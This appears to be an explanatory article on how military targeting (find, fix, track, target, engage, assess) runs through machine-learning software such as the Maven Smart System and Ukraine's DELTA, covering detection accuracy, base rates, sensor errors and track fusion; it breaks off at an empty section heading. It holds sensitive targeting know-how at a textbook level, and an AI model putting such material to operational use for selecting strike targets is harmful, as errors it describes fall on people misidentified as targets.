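# The military kill chain as a machine-learning data pipeline

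## What a kill chain is, and what makes it a data pipeline

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force finds a target, strikes it and assesses the result. The US military calls the steps find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For a long time, people carried out these steps by passing reports between separate offices and computer systems. Armed forces now run much of the sequence through connected software. Programs collect sensor data, machine-learning models pick out possible targets, databases store records on them, and a screen shows options to the person who decides. The main US platform of this kind is the Maven Smart System (MSS), which runs on software from the data-analysis company Palantir.

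### The steps

In October 1996, General Ronald Fogleman, the US Air Force chief of staff, predicted that within the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. The remark became a slogan, and the Air Force later added "engage" and "assess", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

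To find is to notice something that may be a target. To fix it is to establish its exact location, for instance by comparing a new image with an older one that contains landmarks of known position. To track it is to follow it as it moves. The target step covers the decisions about whether to strike, with what, and when. To engage is to strike, although The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* applies the same six steps to non-lethal action such as an airdrop. To assess the strike, analysts start with video from the weapon's camera, then use drones or satellites to look for collapsed structures and secondary explosions, and commanders decide whether to strike again.

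Strictly, the six steps describe dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late for the day's plan. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes this from deliberate targeting, in which staff plan strikes 72 to 96 hours ahead and issue them in a daily air tasking order. MSS supports both. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Palantir documentation that lists deliberate planning among the platform's basic functions.

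The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which did much to shape MSS, divides the work differently in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes soldiers looking for potential targets, identifying them, locating them, filtering out the unlawful ones, ranking the rest by priority, assigning them to firing units and firing. The exercises start with simulations and end with live rounds against practice targets. The Air Force sequence combines three of these steps (filter, prioritise, assign) under the single word "target", and they involve much of the legal and military judgement. The list omits assessment, although analysts do examine the damage afterwards and MSS can store their conclusions.

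### Machine-learning terms

Take a model that looks for military trucks in drone video. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The first step is ingestion, in which software takes in raw data, converts it to a common format and attaches a time and place to each item. A large platform ingests far more than video. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to MSS in 2024, according to CSIS, which cites the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project.

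Before the model can find trucks, developers have to train it. They collect images in which people have marked every truck. Each mark is a label, the answer attached to a training example. The model makes a guess for an image, a program measures how far the guess is from the label, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to bring the next guess a little closer. After many rounds, the developers freeze the parameters and test the model on labelled images they kept out of training. People also use "label" for the tag that a working model puts on an image, but that tag is a guess. It becomes a sound training label once someone confirms or corrects it and developers add it to the training data.

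Inference means running the finished model on new data. The model takes a video frame and returns a list of detections, each with a class ("truck"), a position and a confidence score, often between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance that the detection is right only if developers have checked the scores against real outcomes and calibrated them. Inference does not normally change the model's parameters, so the model stays as the developers delivered it until someone retrains it by running the training procedure again with new labelled examples.

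Suppose 50 military trucks pass under the drone in a day, and the software raises an alert for every detection that scores above 0.5. It raises 60 alerts, of which 40 are right. The other 20 are false positives, such as farm lorries. Precision, the share of alerts that are right, is 40/60, or 67%. Recall, the share of real trucks found, is 40/50, or 80%. If operators raise the threshold to 0.8, they might get 30 alerts with 27 right. Precision would rise to 90% but recall would drop to 54%, so a vendor who quotes only one of these figures gives an incomplete account of the software's performance.

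Precision also depends on where the drone flies. In a district with the same farm traffic but only five military trucks, the same model at its first threshold would find four of them and still raise 20 false alerts, so its precision would fall to 4/24, or 17%.

Maven's early use in Somalia shows why precision and recall need separate names. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that the first Maven detections there were wrong more than half the time, which means precision was below 50%. But during one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. This was a gain in recall, though a single anecdote can't show how large.

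Drift is a model's loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in its training data. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps told Probasco that they noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed. They worked with its developers to improve its performance across different conditions. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall.

### Where the two vocabularies meet

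The table pairs the military steps with their counterparts in a data pipeline, a series of programs in which each uses the previous one's output as its input.

| Kill-chain stage | Scarlet Dragon step | Pipeline counterpart | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Identify | Ingestion of sensor data, then inference | Detections with confidence scores |
| Fix | Locate | Fusion: combining reports from several sensors into one estimate | A position and its uncertainty |
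| Track | No separate step | Linking detections of the same object over time | A track |
| Target | Filter, prioritise, assign | Database entry, ranking, matching to weapons, human approval | A target record, an action proposal and a decision |
| Engage | Fire | Carrying out and logging the approved action | A strike with a time, place and weapon |
| Assess | No separate step | Measuring the outcome | A battle damage assessment, which may supply labels |

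A target record is the database entry for a place, object or person, including what it is and why a force may attack it. An action proposal is a ranked suggestion of what to strike, with which weapon and when. A battle damage assessment (BDA) is an estimate of the physical and functional damage from a strike.

The kill chain matches a data pipeline least closely at its start and end. The military sequence starts with "find", whereas a pipeline starts with whatever data someone has chosen to collect. In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a critical account built around a fictional strike, the monitoring group Airwars therefore makes "sensor and data" the first stage, and its data include phone records, intercepted texts and social-media posts as well as imagery. At the end, a commercial pipeline often records outcomes automatically, as when a shop's software logs whether a customer bought the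 product. A strike changes or destroys what the sensors were measuring, so somebody has to go and look. After the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, experts had to visit sites to establish whether NATO aircraft had hit real Serb vehicles or decoys, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The chain became a pipeline when the handover between stages moved into software. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said that staff used to move detections by hand across eight or nine systems. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration in March 2026 in which he showed the same work inside MSS. A few mouse clicks create a detection and move it into a workflow. The software proposes courses of action and helps identify the best asset for the strike, and the user then selects a course of action and acts on it.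 CSIS adds that users can compare assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, and can watch the strike's effects through surveillance feeds. The demonstration, which one former senior defense official called an "extended Palantir commercial", shows what the interface does but not how well it works in combat.

Joining the stages saves labour but lets errors pass from one stage to the next. If four successive stages each handle 95% of cases correctly, their errors are independent, and nobody catches them, about 81% of cases get through all four without an error (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). A person who checks the output of one stage can raise that figure, provided they can see evidence that didn't come from the earlier stages.

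### A fast loop and a slow loop

In the faster of the kill chain's two loops, data goes from sensor to strike in minutes, and the commander uses a quick assessment to decide whether to strike again. Militaries wanted this speed before they had the AI. During the Kosovo campaign, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft could scan a new spot, send the images to California for analysis and have the results forwarded to a command centre in Italy, sometimes within 12 minutes. According to a 2023 essay in TIME, the cycle takes two or three minutes with Palantir's software, compared with six hours in "the old world". The Kosovo figure was a best case, but it suggests that the six-hour baseline overstates the software's improvement.

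In the slow loop, results and complaints from the field go back to the people who build models and write tactics, who make changes within days to months. The 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and production, each timed to an exercise. Air planning also has a slow loop. U.S. Air Force doctrine describes about five tasking orders in progress at once, with one under assessment, one in execution and three in preparation. According to the doctrine, assessment may lag behind the schedule because it depends on collecting and analysing fresh intelligence. Staff may therefore have planned the next days' strikes before they know what the last ones did.

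A fault in the model can recur on every pass of the fast loop until the slow loop removes it or an operator notices and turns the model off. A ten-minute fast loop, running without pause, would run nearly 13,000 times in 90 days.

### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began as an attempt to reduce the workload of analysts who watched drone video. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded more footage than the analysts could review. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor proposed that AI review the footage first, and a colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a demonstration model, which put a white dot on the screen whenever a given object appeared. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work approved the project in April 2017. Kraus relates that by the end of that year the team had algorithms running in Somalia, where special operators at first found them useless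 and disconnected them.

Google was an early contractor on Maven. Its employees protested in 2018 after learning of the work, and the company decided not to renew its contract, though its algorithms kept supporting Maven in Afghanistan until the contract expired in 2019. By then Palantir was building a platform to display detections together with other data. Its prototype largely won out over rival efforts and became MSS. The 18th Airborne Corps began testing MSS for targeting in 2020, and from 2022 used it to pass "points of interest" to Ukraine's forces. Retired and serving officers disagree about how to classify MSS. Probasco calls it a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes options while a person keeps the formal decision, but General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps, agreed in an interview with Manson that Maven was a weapons system.

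"Maven" is the wider program, which includes the models for recognising targets in imagery, and MSS is the platform that uses those models and much else. From 2022 the Pentagon split the work between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produced the computer-vision models, and the Chief Digital and AI Office, which paid for the MSS licences and managed its text-based functions. The slow loop therefore had to cross between two organisations. MSS has also gained large language models for querying data and suggesting courses of action. Anthropic supplied these until its dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 over limits on their use, after which the department ordered its vendors to remove them. CSIS could not yet tell which company's models would replace them.

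On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make MSS a program of record, a formal acquisition program with its own budget line, by the end of September. His memo, which DefenseScoop obtained, also moved administration of MSS from NGA to the Chief Digital and AI Office (*Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*, 2026). (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors, weapons and commanders across the services.) The contract had already grown from $480 million in May 2024 to a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion a year later.

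Use has grown faster still. A Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). From 1 October, the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon of the commands covered (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Meanwhile, less information about the program is public. The office in charge is now called the Super Intelligence Office, and in late November its spokespersons would not confirm who directs the MSS program (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). That article still refers to the directive to create a program of record and does not report that the Pentagon has completed the change.

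Ukraine built a counterpart, DELTA, during the war with Russia. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it began as a digital map for situational awareness and grew into a wider set of battle-management software. DELTA also stores video evidence of strikes, so it has a role in assessment, the last stage of the chain.

### The claim that the system learns

Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that Stanley has described his goal as a "golden thread" of data that runs from sensors through aggregation and visualisation to decisions and action, ending at the strike. A stronger claim, that damage assessments flow back into the software and the system learns from them, has circulated since the first year of the full-scale war in Ukraine. The columnist David Ignatius made it in December 2022. The TIME essay, written after a visit to Palantir's London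 office, repeated it the next year, describing the return of damage assessments to the algorithm as "where the self-learning happens".

"Learning" could refer to several different operations here. An assessment may only update a target record, for example by removing a destroyed launcher from the list, without changing any model. If one munition keeps failing against one type of bunker, the assessment may change how the software matches weapons to targets. Or developers may use the result of a strike to label the images that led to it, and retrain the detection model on them. The essay claims automatic correction from target identification through to the choice of weapon, but it also makes the weaker claim that feedback "may" serve to refine or replace models.

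It is based on a company demonstration and conversations with Palantir staff, and it identifies no retrained model, training set, or scores from before and after retraining. Evidence for the strongest reading would need all three, with the second score measured on data the model had not seen in training. The improvement Probasco documents, in the algorithm that performed worse as the weather changed, began when soldiers noticed the decline and told the developers.

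## From sensor feeds to detections

The soldiers could report the algorithm's decline because its mistakes appeared on their screens. Much of what happens before a detection reaches a screen is harder to observe. In this first stage of the pipeline, software turns images, sounds and messages into a much shorter list of alerts.

Satellites, like the video feeds that led the Pentagon to start Project Maven, produce more imagery than analysts can review. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. US Central Command had 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources say the number has risen significantly since.

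Ukraine's counterpart is Avengers, a Ministry of Defence project that trains models to find Russian equipment in video. The models run inside Vezha, the part of DELTA that carries live drone feeds. In August 2026 the ministry put the volume at more than 100,000 drone video streams a month (*Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*).

### One frame from a drone

In this invented example, a reconnaissance drone films a road at 30 frames a second, or 108,000 frames an hour. The drone attaches metadata to the video, recording the time, its own position and height, and the direction of the camera. Software uses this metadata to calculate where on the ground each part of the picture lies. If the drone flies 1,000 metres above flat ground and the camera points 45 degrees below the horizon, the centre of the picture is 1,000 metres ahead. An error of one degree in the camera angle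 moves that point by about 35 metres. At a shallower angle of 20 degrees, the same error moves it by about 150 metres.

Clock errors matter too, since a lorry travelling at 60 km/h covers 50 metres in three seconds. In Ukraine, GPS jamming can also make a drone's estimate of its own position wrong. The drone maker Quantum Systems turned to optical navigation for this reason, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth said when he ran the geospatial agency NGA that "you can detect all you want," but a detection without a precise location is a problem (GovCIO Media, *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*).

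The frame then needs converting. Many military sensors were built with their manufacturer's own data format, and before MSS, analysts sometimes worked from printouts collected from terminals in different places. In an interview quoted by CSIS, Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, recalled that staff spent about 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it. A converter puts every time stamp on one clock, every position on one map grid and every image into a size the model accepts. Each step can introduce an error. For example, a seven-metre truck is 14 pixels long in an image with half-metre pixels, but only three or four pixels long if the converter shrinks the image by a factor of four.

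Some systems filter data before sending it. The Palantir software described in the 2023 TIME essay could run algorithms on satellites and download only the images in which they found something valuable. Ukrainian companies put small models on cheap chips aboard drones. Filtering on board saves bandwidth and time, but analysts can't check images that a satellite didn't send, so nobody may find out what the filter missed. Vezha's software uses a milder form of filtering, ranking live streams by how much is happening in them, so feeds over fairly empty fields drop down the list.

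A vision model then processes the image. It is usually a convolutional neural network, which applies small numerical filters across the whole image. The early filters respond to edges and textures, and later layers combine those responses into larger patterns, such as wheels or a gun barrel. For the frame of the road, the model might return three results: a box around one object with the class "truck" and a score of 0.83, a second box around nearly the same pixels with a score of 0.61, and a third box elsewhere with the class "tank" and a score of 0.34. A clean-up program deletes the lower-scoring of the two overlapping boxes. If the alert threshold is 0.5, the possible tank is also removed. The user gets one alert, which MSS shows as a yellow box on the video.

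Other programs look for anomalies instead of a named class. They learn what a place usually looks like and flag departures from that, such as new vehicle traffic at a disused building. An alert means only that something has changed, and Airwars warns that such programs may fail to separate threats from ordinary variation.

Finally, an analyst accepts, rejects or corrects the label. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In the database, such a click looks the same as one made after a careful check. According to CSIS, human operators still did most of the classifying and logging in Vezha in early 2025. Several operators can watch one stream together, and each event they log goes onto DELTA's map with a screenshot, so a later reader can see the image the label was based on.

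### Radar, sound, signals and text

A radar sends out a radio pulse and times the echo. An echo that returns after 100 microseconds comes from an object 15 kilometres away, because the pulse travels there and back at the speed of light. A shift in the echo's frequency gives the object's speed towards or away from the radar. Synthetic aperture radar, one of the sensor types that MSS can draw on, combines echoes received by a moving aircraft or satellite into an image, and it works at night and through cloud. In these images metal corners look bright and smooth surfaces look dark, so developers cannot simply reuse a model they trained on photographs. Radar operators also set a threshold for how strong an echo must be to count as a detection, and lowering it finds more small drones but also more birds.

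Ukraine's Zvook network detects aircraft by sound. Each station costs about $500 and consists of a microphone, a curved mirror that concentrates sound, and a computer the size of a shoebox. One model separates possible aerial threats from cars, birds and voices, and another classifies the threat, for instance as a helicopter or a cruise missile. According to CSIS, a station can pick up a drone up to 4.8 km away and a cruise missile up to 6.9 km away, and DELTA usually shows the detection within 12 seconds. Ukrainian crews keep many radars off to avoid revealing their positions and turn them on when Zvook raises an alert. If Zvook misses an aircraft, the radar may therefore stay off.

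Intercepted signals have a different weakness. The TIME essay explains that they are good for identifying what something is, while imagery shows where it is. A network operator's data can place a phone in an area without establishing who is carrying it. In Airwars's fictional case, a phone enters a monitored area and sends a text, a program translates it, and the words "launching soon" trigger an emergency procedure. The analyst can't read the dialect and has no translator on shift to check the program's translation, which may be wrong.

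Ukraine's forces process three main kinds of text: intercepted Russian communications that software has transcribed, chat messages among their own troops, and reports that civilians submit through chatbots. Programs pick out names, places and equipment. A program might extract an object, a number, a place and a time from "three tanks near the mill at two o'clock", but two villages may each have a mill, and the sender may have written hours after the sighting. CSIS says AI replaces 99% of human labour in sound and text analysis, but this figure doesn't measure how often the AI is wrong.

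### Rare targets and false alerts

A model can classify nearly all vehicles correctly and still produce mostly false alerts. If an area has 10,000 vehicles and 100 are of the type a force is looking for, a model with 90% recall finds 90 of them. If its false-positive rate is 2%, it also wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 other vehicles. The analyst receives 288 alerts, of which 90 are correct, a precision of 31%.

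The cause is the base rate, the share of vehicles that are of the sought type. Here it is 1%, so a 2% false-positive rate among the other 99% produces more false detections than correct ones. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, developers would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.1%.

This also shows why accuracy can mislead. The model classifies 9,792 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, an accuracy of almost 98%, but a program that never raised an alert would score 99%.

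Operators can move the threshold to reduce one kind of error, but doing so increases the other. The table uses the same 10,000 vehicles. Its second row is the case above, and the rates in the other rows are invented.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 8% | 98 | 792 | 2 | 11% |
| Medium | 90% | 2% | 90 | 198 | 10 | 31% |
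| High | 70% | 0.3% | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70% |
| Very high | 40% | 0.05% | 40 | 5 | 60 | 89% |

The right row depends on the consequences of each type of error. A force looking for missile launchers that threaten a city may accept hundreds of false alerts if analysts have time to check them. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson 2026), Manson says people have argued to her that commanders in a Pacific war might use a model that can detect a vessel but not identify it, if commercial ships have had time to leave the area. She adds that the appetite for risk would be much lower on land, especially in a city.

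Police in Roseville, California, found that 71% of 1,427 alerts from the town's licence-plate cameras were wrong, according to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026). The cameras were meant to detect stolen vehicles and vehicles used in felonies, which are a small share of traffic.

CSIS gives Zvook's "rate of false positives" as 1.6%, a figure that also needs careful reading. If it means 1.6% of alerts, more than 98% of alerts are correct. If it means 1.6% of harmless sounds, a station that hears 1,000 cars and tractors and five drones in a day would raise 16 false alerts and at most five true ones.

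### Published figures for Maven

Accounts of Maven's accuracy in its first months differ. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that, a week into combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, says fewer than half of the early detections in Somalia were correct. The two figures may come from different places and weeks. They may also use different measures, since a model can correctly identify most objects in a test and still raise many false alerts over open country.

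The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024. In those figures, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps. Its rate fell below 30% in bad conditions. The figures don't include a false-positive rate, so we can't calculate from them how many of Maven's alerts were right.

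Manson gave more detail in a 2026 interview with The Wire China. When the team took algorithms that worked in deserts to the Philippines, accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The scores began to rise after the vendors retrained the models on new satellite images. Manson also said the team had found it hard to judge the algorithms because it lacked a baseline for human performance, which makes the 84% figure rare.

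Newer public evidence about Maven includes no percentages. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels. By summer 2025 the team could show General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a model that recognised a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy at sea was still "not where anyone would want it to be", and she said in the conversation with Bateman that target recognition on board drones had not succeeded. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war with Iran.

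Official statements are more positive but less specific. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven's models as separating objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the agency has written formal evaluation criteria and accredited two vision models under them, one of them within Maven. Whitworth has said that computer vision helped analysts go through 40% more imagery in a year (Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*), but that figure doesn't show how much they found.

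Vendors have retrained and replaced models since 2024, so the 60% figure is a poor guide to how well Maven performs today. It may well do much better, at least where the Pentagon has collected plenty of images, but the public record does not show how much better.

### What "70% of all enemy targets" means

Ukraine does publish a current figure. The ministry's August release says that its system "detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time", by day and by night. Taken literally, this would require counting every Russian target in the field, including those no drone has filmed. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, makes the narrower claim that the system detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in Vezha's video streams. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, also put the figure at "roughly 70 percent of enemy hardware" and said that detection takes about 2.2 seconds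 (The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026)).

The 70% figure therefore most plausibly means recall for equipment that appears on video. If drones filmed half of the Russian equipment in a sector, the system would detect 35% of all the equipment there. The figure may not cover infantry, who are among the targets in the training data but are smaller than vehicles and usually harder to detect.

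Comparing the 70% with another system's score would still require knowing how the ministry counted misses and whether it scored frames or vehicles. Calculating recall requires a count of what the model missed. If the ministry compared the model's detections with the events that operators logged, a vehicle that both overlooked would not count as a miss, and the true recall would be lower. The unit matters because a tank that stays in view for one second appears in 30 frames. If a model had a 10% chance of detecting it in each frame, and the frames were independent, it would have a 96% chance of detecting it at least once. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real gain is smaller, but a score per vehicle can still be far higher than a score per frame.

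The ministry does not give a false-positive rate, and precision depends heavily on it. For the 10,000 vehicles in the earlier example, with recall at 70%, precision would be 26% if the false-positive rate were 2%, and 88% if it were 0.1%. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, and the defence publisher Janes both attribute the 70% figure to the ministry, so neither confirms it independently.

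The counts of targets are just as hard to interpret. In September 2024 the ministry reported in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* that 12,000 pieces of equipment were detected a week, or about 50,000 a month. United24 Media reported in 2026 that Vezha ran on roughly 50,000 streams and helped to detect "thousands of potential targets each month", which seems like far fewer targets from a larger operation. The counts may differ because only one of them includes repeat sightings of the same vehicle by several drones.

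### Snow, nets and inflatable tanks

A vision model learns whichever patterns in its training images go with the label. If nearly all the tanks in those images stood on sand, some of the patterns may belong to the sand, or to the contrast between the tank and the ground, and will be missing in snow or jungle. The objects change as well. Manson said that in the Philippines both the vehicles and the largely green background were new to the model. In Ukraine, the algorithms couldn't tell intact tanks from tanks that had lost their turrets, so a wreck could appear as a live target.

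Camouflage disrupts the same patterns. A net or a bush breaks up a tank's outline, and a frame of anti-drone netting gives it a shape not found in older images. The Avengers team therefore keeps a separate test set of tanks in different colours, in bushes and under nets. It also found that several small models, each for footage from a particular drone or satellite, were more accurate than one large model. The team saves its slower, after-the-fact analysis for the hardest footage, such as low-resolution video from high altitude.

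Distance and the state of the lens matter too. CSIS reports that recognition on board Ukrainian drones now works at about one kilometre on average in combat, up from 300 metres, and at up to two kilometres in the best conditions. A vendor that quotes the best-case range is therefore quoting about twice the typical one. At sea, a drop of spray on a boat's only camera can disrupt tracking.

Sources disagree about how well machine-learning models handle decoys. The TIME essay argued that the models weigh so many variables that they are very difficult to deceive, and CSIS writes that AI-powered software in Ukraine counters decoys and camouflage that can fool the human eye. Neither gives test results. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, in which the 18th Airborne Corps and the Marines used an algorithm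 and commercial satellite images to identify an inflatable tank standing in the open at a base in North Carolina. Soldiers had put it there as the target, so the exercise succeeded, but the result also shows that a model working from appearance will accept an object that looks right. Data from another type of sensor may expose a decoy, if the force has such data.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian AI company The Fourth Law, said in an interview that the industry still needs standard benchmarks for battlefield performance. The Strategist notes that not all of the AI targeting systems that manufacturers rushed out earlier in the war proved effective. Without a shared test, a buyer has little basis for choosing between claims of 70% and 90%.

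### Directing attention

The military responds to figures like these by saying that the models only tell analysts where to look. Central Command's spokesperson told Manson that AI tools help generate "points of interest". Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command, wrote in a March 2026 post quoted by the Georgetown research centre CSET that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Members of the Maven team told Manson that comparing an algorithm with human analysts is unfair, because the algorithm can search areas that no human could cover and then pass its finds to a person to verify.

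The base-rate example largely supports this argument. An analyst who spends one minute on each vehicle would need 167 hours to check all 10,000, but less than five hours to check the 288 alerts, which include 90 of the 100 sought vehicles. This saves a lot of time even at 31% precision, as long as the analyst rejects the 198 false alerts and the image has enough detail to do so.

The argument is much weaker for missed objects. Ten of the sought vehicles produce no alert, and an analyst with a queue of 288 alerts has no particular reason to look for them. If snow cut the recall to 30%, the model would miss 70 vehicles and the queue would be shorter, so a busy headquarters could easily conclude that fewer vehicles were present. To notice the difference, somebody has to keep checking a sample of the footage in which the model found nothing.

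## From detections to tracked objects

A list of detections does not show how many objects there are. Three detections on one road may come from three trucks, or from a single truck that two drones and a radar picked up at slightly different times. Before anyone can count the trucks or follow one, software has to decide which detections come from the same object and combine them into a track. Each track has an estimated position and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.

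CSIS writes that MSS fuses all its available sources on one map, but it does not name the algorithms. The tracking methods below are the standard ones, described in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026). The numbers in the worked examples are invented.

### Levels of fusion

Engineers usually divide the work according to a model from the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US government committee that oversaw defence research. *DF-DM* (2024), a paper on combining different kinds of data, dates the model to 1987. *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (2025) calls it the de facto standard. The table follows a 1999 revision of the model.

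| JDL level | What the software works out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signals and features | A patch of pixels with the outline of a vehicle |
| 1 | Single objects | A truck, with its position and speed |
| 2 | Relationships between objects | The truck belongs to a supply convoy |
| 3 | Consequences | The convoy could reach an artillery battery within an hour |
| 4 | How to improve the estimate | A drone should take a second look |

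Researchers later proposed adding a level 5 for the human user. Programs don't have to work through the levels in order. *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* (Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, 2004) points out that software can estimate a threat directly from a single object, and can treat a brigade either as one object or as a structure made of many. Errors still spread between levels. If the tracker counts one truck twice at level 1, the truck may look like two vehicles travelling together at level 2.

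### One clock and one map

To compare two reports, the software first has to convert them to the same time reference and coordinate system. It needs the time when the sensor took the measurement, which may be well before the message arrived. A lorry travelling at 60 km/h moves half a metre in the 30 milliseconds a radar message might take to arrive. If a soldier types the sighting into a chat ten minutes later, the lorry may be 10 kilometres away.

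Gammelli and colleagues recommend that the software keep a short history of its past estimates. When a late report arrives, the software goes back to the moment of measurement, inserts the report there and recalculates the later estimates. In their example, software with one second of history can use satellite-navigation fixes that arrive 0.3 seconds late. If a report is older than the stored history, the software has to discard it or give it less weight.

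Coordinates need similar care, because heat and wear can gradually shift a sensor on its mounting and cause the angle error described earlier. If one sensor is always off in the same direction, the software can compare its readings with those of the others and estimate the offset as one more unknown.

Late data can also corrupt a database that people don't usually think of as a tracker. Suppose a drone films a launcher beside a mill at 14:00. At 14:20 a soldier reports that the yard is empty, but he looked at 13:30. If the database always uses the report that arrived last, the launcher disappears from the map. Llinas and colleagues write that the order in which reports arrive has nothing to do with their importance. They describe systems that keep rejected reports and can restore them if later evidence fits. Even with correct times, the software must determine whether two conflicting reports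 mean that one is wrong or that the launcher has moved.

### Matching reports to tracks

Two independent sensors report an object on the same road. One places it 100 metres from a junction, with a standard deviation of 30 metres, and the other places it at 150 metres, with a standard deviation of 40 metres. (The standard deviation is a measure of the typical error. If errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds are smaller than this.)

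The reports are 50 metres apart. The software divides this gap by the gap that sensor errors alone would typically produce, √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres, to get a normalised distance of 1. It then accepts the pair if this distance is below a threshold, a test called a gate. A common threshold is about 2.6, which lets through 99% of true matches.

Reports that pass the gate may still come from different objects. With these sensors, the gate accepts any two reports up to 129 metres apart, which on a busy road could include reports from several other trucks. If both sensors had a standard deviation of 5 metres, the normalised distance would be about 7 and the software would treat the reports as coming from two objects. Less precise sensors make false matches more likely because the gate accepts reports that are farther apart.

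When several detections pass several gates, the software has to match them to objects. Suppose it predicts truck A at 100 metres and truck B at 60 metres, and new detections arrive at 90 and 125 metres. A simple program might start by giving A the nearest detection, at 90 metres, which leaves B with the one at 125 metres, 65 metres from its predicted position. A better program compares all the pairs together and gives A the detection at 125 metres and B the one at 90 metres, so neither truck is more than 30 metres from its predicted position. The Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the smallest total distance, even for large numbers of objects.

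This method still picks one answer. In ambiguous cases, some trackers update each track with a weighted mixture of the possible detections. Others keep several versions of the history and use later frames to choose between them. A tracker can also compare appearance, which helps if one truck is green and the other white but not if both are the same model.

### The Kalman update

Once the software has matched a report to a track, it updates the track's position. The usual method is the Kalman filter, which moves the predicted position part of the way towards the new measurement:

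new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

In this simple case, the gain, K, is the prediction's variance (its standard deviation squared) divided by the sum of the prediction's and the measurement's variances, so it lies between 0 and 1. K is large when the prediction is much less certain than the measurement, which moves the estimate most of the way to the measurement, and it shrinks as the sensor gets noisier.

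If the first report is the prediction and the second is the measurement, then K = 900/(900 + 1,600) = 0.36, and the new estimate is 100 + 0.36 × 50 = 118 metres. The new variance is (1 − 0.36) × 900 = 576, so the standard deviation is 24 metres. The combined estimate is more precise than either report, and it lies closer to the report from the better sensor.

Between measurements, the filter predicts where the object has gone, and the prediction becomes less certain over time. If the truck moves away from the junction at about 10 metres a second, with a standard deviation of 1 metre a second, its predicted distance from the junction a minute later is 718 metres, with a standard deviation of 65 metres. The gate widens as the uncertainty grows, so after a minute without a measurement the tracker is more likely to pick up the wrong truck.

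Developers can check whether the stated uncertainties are realistic without knowing any true positions. If the uncertainties are realistic, the squared normalised distances between predictions and matched measurements should follow a known statistical distribution. Gammelli and colleagues treat a persistent departure from that distribution as a sign of a clock error, a shifted sensor or a hidden dependence between sources.

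### When two reports share a source

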